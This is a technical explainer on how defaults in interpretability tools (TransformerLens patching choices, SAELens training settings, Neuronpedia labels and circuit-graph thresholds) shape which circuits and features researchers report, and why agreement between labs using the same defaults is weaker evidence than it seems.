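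Text generation is an exception in the new loader. Its `generate` function accepts the start-token setting but ignores it and follows the tokenizer's convention, because overriding that convention can degrade the text. GPT-2's tokenizer does not add a start token, so a researcher who caches activations for a prompt and then generates from the same string gives the model two different inputs.

### What to put in place of an activation

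A hook point specifies where to intervene, but the researcher must still choose what value to put there. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on clean prompts and 1 on corrupted ones. We can split this into a constant 2, perhaps because the head promotes names in general, plus or minus 1 for the particular name. On clean prompts, replacing the head's output with zeros lowers the logit difference by 3. Replacing it with its mean over equal numbers of both prompts lowers it by 1, and replacing it with its value from a corrupted prompt lowers it by 2. All three are called ablations, but they give different estimates of the head's importance because they remove different things.

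*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of such choices. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by replacing a key word with a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") or by adding strong random noise to the word's embedding. When they patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak did not stand out with word swaps. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. Earlier researchers had used noise when they concluded that early-middle MLPs were central to recalling facts.

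Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's ordinary mechanisms. Their evidence comes from the John-and-Mary task, known as indirect object identification (IOI). Certain heads in GPT-2 Small normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a word swap, they attend to the new correct name in the same way, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, the word swap gave the sharper peak.

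The choice of metric also changed the results. With word swaps, the last token of the subject mattered 4.33 times as much as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much by logit difference. With noise instead of word swaps, the ratio by logit difference was 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more.

Measuring probability can also miss components that hurt performance. One head in the IOI circuit makes the correct name less likely. After corruption, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, and detection required a drop of at least 0.027. This head scored −0.022, so it was missed using probability, but it was detected using logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps and logit difference for these reasons.

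### How a circuit's score depends on the test

Researchers test a whole circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking how much of the model's logit difference remains, a measure called faithfulness. Miller and colleagues identified six choices in such a test, including whether to replace components or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven studies they surveyed made the same six choices.

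They then retested the best-known example, a circuit for IOI that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. The original test gave 87%, but other reasonable tests gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score also varied with the number of prompts used to compute a mean, and with whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. For example, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on each. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing each percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

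Some of these choices should follow from the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues argue convincingly that a circuit defined by connections should be tested by cutting connections. They find no such rule for choosing the value that replaces what a connection carries. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. That connection belongs to the circuit if its value is replaced with zeros, which destroy the information and make the model fail, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which preserves the information. An earlier comparison had scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit required under zero ablation, although the algorithms replaced activations with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues corrected this mismatch and had all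 three algorithms work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) try to make circuits comparable by setting one convention for everyone. They supply one fixed alternative input for each kind of change to a prompt and always replace activations outside the circuit with those from that input. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and measure how far faithfulness is from 1 on average. Zero is the best score, and a random circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small scores 0.75.

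They ran the same fast search method, edge attribution patching, with three replacement values. The first two columns are distances, so lower is better. The third measures how well the method ranks the true connections in a model trained to contain a known circuit, so higher is better.

| Value used in the search | IOI in GPT-2 Small | IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from the alternative input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
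| Mean activation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Learned constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The choice makes a large difference for GPT-2 and a small one for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues point out that the first method has an advantage because its search resembles the test. That advantage disappears in the last column, where the true connections are known, which supports their explanation, although the column covers only one model.

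Using the same convention makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that a circuit would score well under another convention. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found all its circuits for completing Python documentation using activations from corrupted prompts. When the test uses mean activations instead, some of the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92.

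### Which of these choices come from a library?

TransformerLens and nnsight leave most patching choices to the user, who supplies the corrupted prompt, the replacement value and the metric. Two laboratories using TransformerLens will probably share hook points and a start token, but they may well patch differently. If they do and still find the same heads, their agreement does not come from a shared patching convention.

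Specialised packages for finding circuits build in more of the decisions. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer produces substantially different circuits. Few users would think of that order as a setting, and everyone who runs the same code with the same order gets the same circuit.

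Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this sensitivity with another package, EAP-IG, and kept its default settings except the ones they were testing. When they varied the type of resampling, the way of combining scores across prompts, the intervention, the estimation method and the pruning all at once, they got many different circuits from GPT-2 Small for a single task, predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. No method consistently produced circuits with a higher overlap, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

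*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that circuits also change when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution or rephrase the old ones. Two laboratories that use the same package on the same published prompts would see neither kind of variation.

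## How do SAELens settings affect which features are found?

A patching experiment works on an existing model, but someone has to train an SAE first, and the trainer's settings help determine which latents it contains. Most users never choose those settings. In their guide to version 6, the SAELens developers expect most people to load existing SAEs rather than train their own.

### The loss and the architectures

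The standard SAE in SAELens adds two things to the basic form given earlier. The encoder can subtract the decoder's bias from the input, so that *f* = ReLU(*z*) with

*z* = *W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc

and the penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its direction in the decoder:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

where *d*ᵢ is the column of *W*_dec that latent *i* contributes to the reconstruction. The factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖ closes a loophole. Without it, the SAE could halve every *f*ᵢ and double every *d*ᵢ, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty. SAELens has always included this factor since version 6. The older code by default held every column at length one, which also closes the loophole.

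Subtracting *b*_dec from the input is optional, and the advice on it has changed. SAELens' current tutorial, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, turns the subtraction on, while an older edition turns it off. The source code from before version 6 had it on by default, beside a note that read "Not currently advised". The setting does not limit what the SAE can compute, because *b*_enc can absorb the difference, but it may affect what the SAE learns.

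The L1 penalty in a standard SAE makes active latents too small. If a latent should have the value *a*, and its direction has length one and doesn't overlap with any other, then minimising (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* gives *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 5, a latent that should be 10 comes out as 7.5, one that should be 3 as 0.5, and one that should be 2 as 0.

JumpReLU SAEs avoid this shrinkage by giving each latent a threshold θ. The latent keeps its full value when *z* is above θ and is zero otherwise, and the penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of their size. If each active latent adds 5 to the loss, keeping a latent lowers the total loss when *a*² is more than 5. A latent of 3 then stays at 3, and a latent of 2 still becomes zero. Gated SAEs, an earlier design, also aim to reduce the shrinkage.

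TopK SAEs enforce sparsity without a penalty by keeping the *k* largest latents on each token and setting the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so *k* is the average number kept per token. Suppose *k* is 2, one token has latents with values of 9, 8, 7 and 1, and another has 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 8 and 7 for the first token and 3 for the second.

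The meaning of *k* also depends on the library. In SAELens it is the average number of active latents per token, but in an example for the Kempner Institute's Overcomplete library, `top_k = 50` is the total for the batch. Reusing a *k* of 50 from SAELens in Overcomplete, with a batch of 4,096 tokens, would give about one active latent for every 82 tokens.

The SAELens developers label BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs "SOTA" (state of the art), and standard, TopK and Gated SAEs "legacy". The labels are recommendations, and the library will train all six. The first complete example in the tutorial trains a standard SAE, so a beginner who copies it gets an architecture that the developers, on the same page, advise against for best performance.

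### Defaults, tutorial values and advice

SAELens's default settings are very different from the example values in its tutorial, which apply only if the user copies them. The table also includes the method for training SAEs at Anthropic that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuits Updates*.

| Setting | SAELens code before version 6 | Current SAELens tutorial, first example | Anthropic |
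|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Standard | Standard | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | 0.001 | 5 | 20, for a different penalty |
| Scaling of activations | None | To a mean norm of √*d* | To a mean norm of √*d* |
| Width of the SAE | 4 times the input | 16 times the input | Not fixed |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Context length in tokens | 128 | 256 | Not given |
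| Training tokens | 2 million | 123 million | Varies |
| Random seed | 42 | 42 | Not given |

Version 6 may have changed some of the values in the second column. The current default for TopK and BatchTopK is *k* = 100, which the tutorial's examples also use. The tutorial warns that the defaults may not be optimal for real SAEs.

Learning-rate schedules, which the table leaves out, also differ. SAELens keeps the learning rate constant by default. Stevens, who published notes on training SAEs, raises it linearly at the start and then lowers it to zero along a cosine curve, while Google used a cosine curve for the initial rise.

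### Scaling the activations

The norm of the residual stream varies between models and between layers, and this changes the effect of λ. With the option `expected_average_only_in`, SAELens multiplies every activation by one constant,

*s* = √*d* / (mean of ‖*x*‖)

where *d* is the number of entries in *x*. For GPT-2 Small *d* is 768, so √*d* is about 27.7. If the activations have a mean norm of 100, *s* is 0.277.

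A user who loads an SAE trained this way and omits the scaling gives it inputs 3.6 times too large. Suppose a latent has a bias of −1 and the encoder contributes 0.5 on the scaled activation. The sum is −0.5, so the latent is off. Without scaling, the encoder contributes 1.8, the sum is 0.8, and the latent turns on. Omitting the scaling can also turn a latent off. If the bias is 0.5 and the encoder contributes −0.3 on the scaled activation, the sum should be 0.2, but without scaling it is −0.58. The user would then read Neuronpedia labels for the wrong set of latents.

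The documentation in the older source code wrongly describes the option as dividing activations by their average norm, while the code uses the formula above. A user who followed the description would give the SAE inputs with a mean norm of 1 instead of 27.7.

A trainer can also fold the constant into the SAE after training, by multiplying *W*_enc by *s* and dividing *W*_dec and *b*_dec by it (for an SAE that does not subtract *b*_dec from its input). The folded SAE takes unscaled activations, and scaling them first would make the inputs 3.6 times too small.

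Scaling also changes the effect of a given λ. If *x* and *f* are both multiplied by *s*, the squared error is multiplied by *s*² but the penalty only by *s*. A coefficient of 5 on scaled activations is therefore equivalent to 5/*s* on raw ones, which is about 18 in this example and 72 in a layer with a mean norm of 400. A researcher who used 18 on raw activations in both layers would get a much weaker penalty in the second, and probably a denser SAE. Conerly and colleagues say they scale activations so that the same coefficient means the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

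Implementations also differ in whether they sum or average the squared error over the input's dimensions. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a post with advice on SAEs for one-layer models, averages it. With 768 dimensions, a coefficient of 5 under the sum corresponds to 0.0065 under the average. A coefficient from another project can't be interpreted without knowing the loss and scaling used with it. Nous Research's instructions for coding agents use λ = 0.00008 with the same scaling as the SAELens tutorial, which uses 5. Under the summed loss, a coefficient of 0.00008 would have almost no effect.

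### Context length, training tokens and the place of reading

An SAE trained on contexts of 128 tokens gets no activations from later positions. Its training data therefore has no examples of properties that only appear after several paragraphs, such as a reference to something 500 tokens earlier. The SAELens developers say that longer contexts give better SAEs but slow training.

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* also uses a context length of 128 tokens, but says it should have been longer and "accidentally stuck from early testing". There is no evidence that SAELens's old default of 128 has the same origin.

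Context length can also change the scaling constant. The older SAELens code puts a start token in each context by default and includes it when measuring the mean norm. If the start token has a norm of 3,000 and the others 100, as before, the mean is 123 with contexts of 128 tokens and 103 with contexts of 1,024. After scaling, ordinary tokens have a norm of 22.6 with the shorter contexts and 27.0 with the longer ones, so the same λ has a slightly stronger effect on them when contexts are short.

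The number of training tokens limits which rare properties an SAE can learn. If a property appears on one token in a million, the old default of 2 million tokens includes about two examples, the tutorial's run about 123, and a run of 2 billion about 2,000. Two groups that use short runs may agree that a model has no latent for a rare concept only because neither SAE was trained on enough examples of it.

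The hook point determines which activations the SAE trains on, and therefore which features it can find. The tutorial's example trains on the output of one MLP, not on the whole residual stream. The SAELens developers write that training on a Hugging Face model should work the same as training on a TransformerLens model once the user changes the hook name. For GPT-2, however, this depends on whether TransformerLens centres the weights. The developers recommend setting `center_writing_weights` to False, which removes the difference caused by centring.

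### What happens when L0 is wrong

A small example shows why *k* affects which features are found as well as the quality of the reconstruction. Suppose a model represents two properties with perpendicular unit vectors *u* and *v*. Out of 100 tokens, 50 have only *u*, 20 have only *v*, and 30 have both, so the correct average number of active latents is 1.3 per token.

The table gives the lowest total squared error that each of three possible sets of latents can reach. SAE activations cannot be negative, and each direction has length one. The last column uses BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

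| Directions of the latents | One latent per token | Two latents per token | Average of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| *u* and *u* + *v* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *u* + *v*, *u* − *v* and *v* − *u* | 35 | 0 | 20 |

With one latent per token, the correct directions have a higher error than the mixed pair in the second row. They miss half of every token that has both properties, while the mixed pair makes a small error on tokens that have only *v*. Training would therefore favour a latent that combines two properties because they often appear together. With two latents per token, the correct directions and the wrong ones in the last row both reach zero error, so the loss does not favour either. The correct pair has the lowest error of the three only when the average number of latents per token is right.

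Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, and it may differ between layers, so a default of *k* = 100 could be too low for one layer and too high for another. In toy models, where the true features are known, standard SAEs tend to settle near the correct L0 for any sensible λ. JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's method also do this, but less consistently. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have a fixed *k*, so training cannot correct a poor choice of *k*.

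Results from SAEBench fit this account. Its RAVEL test checks whether changing an SAE's latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, an intervention should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A latent that mixed the country with the language would do badly. Karvonen and colleagues find that scores on this test generally rise with L0. Mixing at low L0 would produce this pattern, but an SAE with more active latents also keeps more information in general, which could raise the scores too.

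Among the SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka architecture did best on RAVEL. Matryoshka SAEs have several nested widths, such as 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, and the latents within each width must reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages general latents in the first group and counters absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake latent does.

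A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent correlated features separately, so one latent can blend several of them, which researchers call hedging. The SAELens developers warn that Matryoshka SAEs are more prone to hedging, particularly when the innermost group is very narrow. Two laboratories that both chose Matryoshka SAEs because of the "SOTA" label and copied the same nested widths could find the same blended latents.

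A wider SAE does not necessarily solve the problem. In the example with one latent per token, a third latent would let the SAE learn *u* + *v* as a separate latent alongside *u* and *v*. Similarly, in real SAEs, a latent for "Einstein" in a large SAE can break down into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" in a smaller one. If one laboratory reports an Einstein latent and another does not, a difference in SAE width may be the reason.

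### Why few people trained JumpReLU SAEs

A threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually doesn't switch the latent on or off, and so changes nothing. The original JumpReLU method, from Google DeepMind, therefore uses an approximate gradient that is nonzero only when *z* falls within a small window around the threshold. The width of this window is a setting called the bandwidth.

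| SAELens settings | Starting threshold | Bandwidth | Values of *z* that can move the threshold at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default before version 6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.0015 |
| Default in version 6 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.015 to 0.035 |
| Tutorial example of Anthropic's method | 0.1 | 2 | −0.9 to 1.1 |

With the old default, very few values of *z* fell inside the window, so the thresholds received little information. The developers widened it in version 6 to make training more responsive. They write that even now DeepMind's version needs more tuning and works best with 2 billion tokens or more. Someone who stopped after a few hundred million tokens might see L0 barely move and conclude that the method did not work. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a developer of the method suspects that any single bandwidth is too narrow for some features and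 too wide for others.

Conerly and colleagues changed the method in ways that make it easier to train. They let the approximate gradient reach all of the SAE's parameters instead of only the thresholds, and they use the penalty

λ Σ tanh(4 *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖)

The function tanh rises quickly and then levels off at 1. With ‖*d*ᵢ‖ = 1, a latent with activation 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, while activations of 1 and 10 both add almost exactly λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active latents, but it still has a useful slope for small activations. A second, much smaller penalty applies to latents that are off and helps keep them from staying off permanently.

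This description appeared in January 2025 without code or benchmarks, and the method seems to have attracted little outside interest until SAELens added it. Until then, most people used BatchTopK, which is far easier to train. The difficulty of the available JumpReLU code is a plausible reason, though nobody has measured how much it mattered. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but because JumpReLU is hard to train, this result may partly reflect how well the researchers trained it. On a later probing test with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's method did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

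### Code that differs from the paper

Even the SAELens version of Anthropic's method is not an exact copy. The example meant to match Anthropic's setup uses a sparsity coefficient of 5, while Conerly and colleagues suggest 20 as a reasonable default, though they also mention values around 10 in the same description. The starting threshold may also differ. Conerly and colleagues define *t* as the logarithm of the threshold and say they initialise *t* to 0.1. Taken literally, this makes the threshold about 1.1, eleven times the 0.1 in SAELens. They may have meant the threshold itself, and training adjusts the value in any case, but a programmer had to choose one reading for everyone who uses the library.

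Matching-pursuit SAEs, a research architecture, choose latents one at a time. After each choice, the SAE subtracts that latent's contribution from the activation and looks for the latent that best fits the remainder. The SAELens developers document two changes to the original method. They add a decoder bias, because they think centring the inputs is a good idea, and they limit the number of steps, because training is otherwise very slow. The default limit equals the input dimension, so an SAE with 1,024 input dimensions and 16,384 latents takes at most 1,024 steps, whereas matching the original would require a limit of 16,384. Users can undo both changes, but a result obtained with the defaults tests a modified method.

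SAELens also converts BatchTopK SAEs to JumpReLU SAEs with a fixed threshold when it saves them, because selecting the largest latents across a batch would make one text's latents depend on which other texts were processed with it. In the example with two tokens, any threshold between 2 and 3 would keep the same four latents. The published BatchTopK method also switches to a single threshold after training. But a researcher who classified SAEs by the architecture in their saved files would count BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU. With a fixed threshold, the average number of active latents may also differ from *k* on text unlike the training data.

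SAELens version 6 removed several older training options, including some ways of initialising the decoder and a technique for reviving dead latents. Retraining an old SAE exactly may therefore require an old release.

### Random seeds and shared settings

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found similar instability in other models and layers. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than standard ones, even at the same sparsity.

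This makes SAELens's seed of 42 more important than it looks. If two laboratories keep it and use the same data, settings and software version, their SAEs should start from the same weights and train on the activations in the same order. The SAEs may then agree on nearly every latent, including those that a different seed would have replaced. If both laboratories load the same published SAE, the latents are identical, so the agreement provides no evidence about the training.

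Changing the seed would not necessarily reveal that *k* is too low, because in the example above the mixed latents give a lower loss for every seed. Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of quality, does not reveal it either, since the mixed latents reconstruct the activations better than the correct ones. Two groups using different seeds and the same *k* could therefore both find the same latent combining two separate properties. A third group that trained at several values of *k* might see that latent split.

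Scaling errors are easier to notice because an SAE that receives inputs 3.6 times too large usually reconstructs them badly, which should be clear to anyone who checks the reconstruction error. Two laboratories that ran the same faulty script without this check would still get the same wrong latents.

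## What does Neuronpedia fix in advance for everyone who uses its pages?

Many researchers who cite Neuronpedia run no code. They open the page for a latent, read its label and quote it. Somebody else has already chosen the SAE, the sample of text, the language model and the instructions used to produce that label.

### How a latent gets its page

The pages come from SAEDashboard, an open-source program. It runs a language model over a sample of text, passes the activations through an SAE and collects examples and statistics for each latent. Its introductory example loads GPT-2 Small with the older TransformerLens loader and the SAE with SAELens, so the results depend on the weight processing and start token described earlier. The example also uses 16-bit numbers, and TransformerLens warns against processing weights at that precision. Neuronpedia's staff use a separate runner, whose settings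 may differ.

Each Neuronpedia page lists part of its configuration. The table compares the page for a latent in Pythia-70M with the page for one in Gemma-2B.

| | Pythia-70M, layer 2, latent 10654 | Gemma-2B, layer 10, latent 1284 |
|---|---|---|
| Text searched for examples | 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens, from the Pile | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, from OpenWebText |
| Context length of the SAE | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
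| Label | "references to sample sizes in research contexts" | "references to large population counts, particularly in the millions" |
| Model that wrote the label | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |

These samples contain about 4.2 million and 3.1 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a million would have only three or four examples, so all of them would count as "top" examples. The prompts stop at 128 tokens, so the Gemma page doesn't show how the latent behaves later in a document.

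### Who writes the label, and from what

Both labels come from Neuronpedia's older method, *oai_token-act-pair*, which uses prompts that OpenAI published in 2023. The labelling model receives excerpts as lists of tokens, each paired with the latent's activation, and describes what the active tokens have in common.

This method often misses latents that predict the next token. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers". The token after each peak was always "8", and Neuronpedia's new method, *np_max-act-logits*, produced the label "say 8". It gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token, the tokens that follow the peaks, and the ten tokens whose logits the latent raises most, with an instruction to answer very briefly. Lin concedes that the new method may do worse on subtle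 patterns in longer texts, though he had not found a case. A latent that responds to a name 100 tokens earlier might be such a case, because the name would fall outside the excerpt.

Even with the method fixed, the label depends on the model that writes it. For one latent in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The displayed excerpt is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so Gemini seems to have labelled the word fragment and GPT-4.1 nano the subject matter. With the older method, GPT-4 Turbo labelled a GPT-2 neuron as words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 labelled it as mentions of a specific NBA player and runs of repeated numerals. Models sometimes agree, as when Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both wrote "consciousness" for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B.

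### What the score on a label measures

Many labels have no score. Where there is one, it often comes from a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads the label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, then answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. In Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the score is

(TP/P + TN/N) / 2

where TP/P is the share of activating excerpts that the model accepts and TN/N the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. According to the documentation, each run uses 100 excerpts of each kind and marks the same proportion of tokens in both.

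The stored runs look different. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 runs for 500 random latents from a GPT-2 Small SAE and reports that a typical run has 20 activating excerpts and 5 non-activating ones. With only five non-activating excerpts, one wrong answer on them moves the score by 0.1. These excerpts also had more marks on average than the activating ones, 3.6 compared with 1.9.

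Chen then showed that a rule could pass the test without reading the label. Neuronpedia had cut the activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the peak, so the ninth token was usually the peak and usually marked, while in non-activating excerpts the ninth token was almost never marked. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that did the original scoring averaged 0.838. The runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code and inferred the random seed. When he instead assumed the marks were at random positions in the non-activating excerpts, the rule scored 0.880, which was not clearly better than the models. A rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969 and did not depend on the seed.

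The three language models Chen checked don't appear to have relied on the ninth token being marked, since they accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating excerpts where it was unmarked. Whether they used the number of marks is unresolved.

Chen also tested whether the cropped excerpts change which labels look best. He had Jev, a commercial model, predict activations token by token from the labels of 49 latents. The mean correlation with the true activations was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on longer passages cut at random positions. The latents nevertheless ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.732). Giving Jev the wrong labels on the longer passages reduced the correlation to 0.013, so the labels carry information about when these latents are active, even though the level of a stored score is hard to interpret.

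*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that the choice of text and the particular examples drawn affect scores more than the SAE's architecture does, so a small difference in scores between two architectures could come from the excerpts.

### Can a random model get good labels?

Even an accurate label can reveal little about what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the models before any training. As a control, they fed trained models a fresh random vector for each token, so that a word had no consistent representation. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged labels for 100 latents per SAE.

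For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. This can happen because a random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, and some of that information remains in its activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "story". The label "story" would then be correct and score highly, although the network has learned nothing about stories.

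Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random models. Labels about one word are therefore the weakest evidence of learned computation, and labels about abstract properties in late layers are probably better evidence.

Earlier work gives some reason not to generalise from this. Researchers at Anthropic found that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues report that random models also scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia size, and that the gap narrowed in larger models. They suggest that chess differs because useful concepts in a board game need not be rare in the way that words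 are. They claim only that a good average score does not establish that SAEs learn something from the model's training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

Individual Neuronpedia labels also vary substantially in reliability, according to Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *SAEVerbalizer*. To choose pairs of latents and labels for training a model that writes labels, they had a language model judge whether each latent's examples shared a coherent pattern, how specific the label was, and how consistently the examples supported it. They trained only on pairs that scored well enough. Such a filter can catch a vague or poorly supported label, but it relies on the same kind of evidence that produced the label.

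*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels by generating text from them. Neuronpedia labelled one latent as third-person singular verbs, but text written to fit that label did not activate the latent. It was activated by the word "Hates" in film titles. This is one of two cases chosen to illustrate a competing method, so it doesn't show how often labels fail.

### One page, one measurement

Two papers that quote the same Neuronpedia label rely on a phrase that one model wrote once, from one set of excerpts. Their agreement about what the latent represents therefore counts as one observation, and if the label is wrong, both papers repeat the mistake. Two laboratories that accept the same TransformerLens default still run the code separately, usually on their own prompts, so a fluke in one experiment may not occur in the other.

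Research on labelling can have the same problem. *SAGE* (2025) compares a new labelling method with Neuronpedia's, and takes the example texts and activation values from Neuronpedia. This makes the comparison fair, but an error in those values would affect both methods. Meng and colleagues measure their model's success by its agreement with other filtered Neuronpedia labels, though they acknowledge that agreement does not prove correctness. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) is more cautious and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check its own.

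Research groups can converge on an SAE in the same way. Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of SAEs and transcoders (explained below) for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes at least two widths per layer, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and several ranges of L0. It recommends the 262,000-latent SAEs with an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people, and Meng and colleagues used that width and sparsity. Using a well-tested SAE is sensible, but every group that follows the advice for the same model and layer studies the same latents.

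### How a threshold decides what a circuit graph shows

To draw a circuit graph, Neuronpedia's server replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output using a few active latents. The graph has nodes for these latents, the input tokens, the likely next tokens and the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. For Gemma-2-2B, the server can use the original Gemma Scope transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. This choice changes the nodes in the graph for the same prompt. Neither set explains why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a kind of graph with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B.

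The full graph is too large to read, so the software prunes it. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the prediction and keeps the fewest whose combined influence reaches a threshold, then prunes the connections the same way. The server uses a library called circuit-tracer, documented in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. The table compares the library's defaults with the values in the example request from Neuronpedia's instructions for the server. Users can change these values, and the website's defaults may differ from the example.

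| Setting | circuit-tracer default | Neuronpedia's example request |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens traced | At most 10, aiming to cover 95% of the probability | Same |
| Maximum number of latent nodes | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Node threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edge (connection) threshold | 0.98 | 0.85 |

To illustrate the effect of these numbers, suppose a model completes "The currency used in Kyoto is the" with "yen", and five latents have all the influence in the graph.

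| Latent | Share of influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| currency | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| say a currency | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Kyoto | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Asian cities | 0.08 | 1.00 |

At a node threshold of 0.8, the graph keeps the first three latents. A reader would see "Kyoto" leading directly to "yen" and might conclude that the model had memorised the pair. At 0.9, the graph also includes the "Japan" latent and shows a path on which the model first identifies the country.

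The edge threshold can remove the same path. Suppose the "Japan" latent is still in the graph, and five connections have shares of 0.45, 0.30, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.06. The last two are Kyoto to Japan and Japan to yen. The first three add up to 0.87, so the example request's threshold of 0.85 keeps only those three and drops both connections through Japan. The library's default of 0.98 keeps all five. Two researchers who traced the same computation could therefore give opposite answers about whether the model identifies the country.

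So a path's absence from a graph is weak evidence that the model does not use it, especially when the thresholds are unknown. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* lists the generation and pruning settings as optional fields, so someone can upload a valid graph without them.

### What readers can check for themselves

A label on a public page is also much easier to challenge than one in a paper's appendix. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* warns that the top examples can be misleading and describes testing latents on new text as crucial. A reader who doubts the label "citation numbers" can type in a list of references and see whether the latent activates. Readers can also leave a comment or use a different model to generate a second label.

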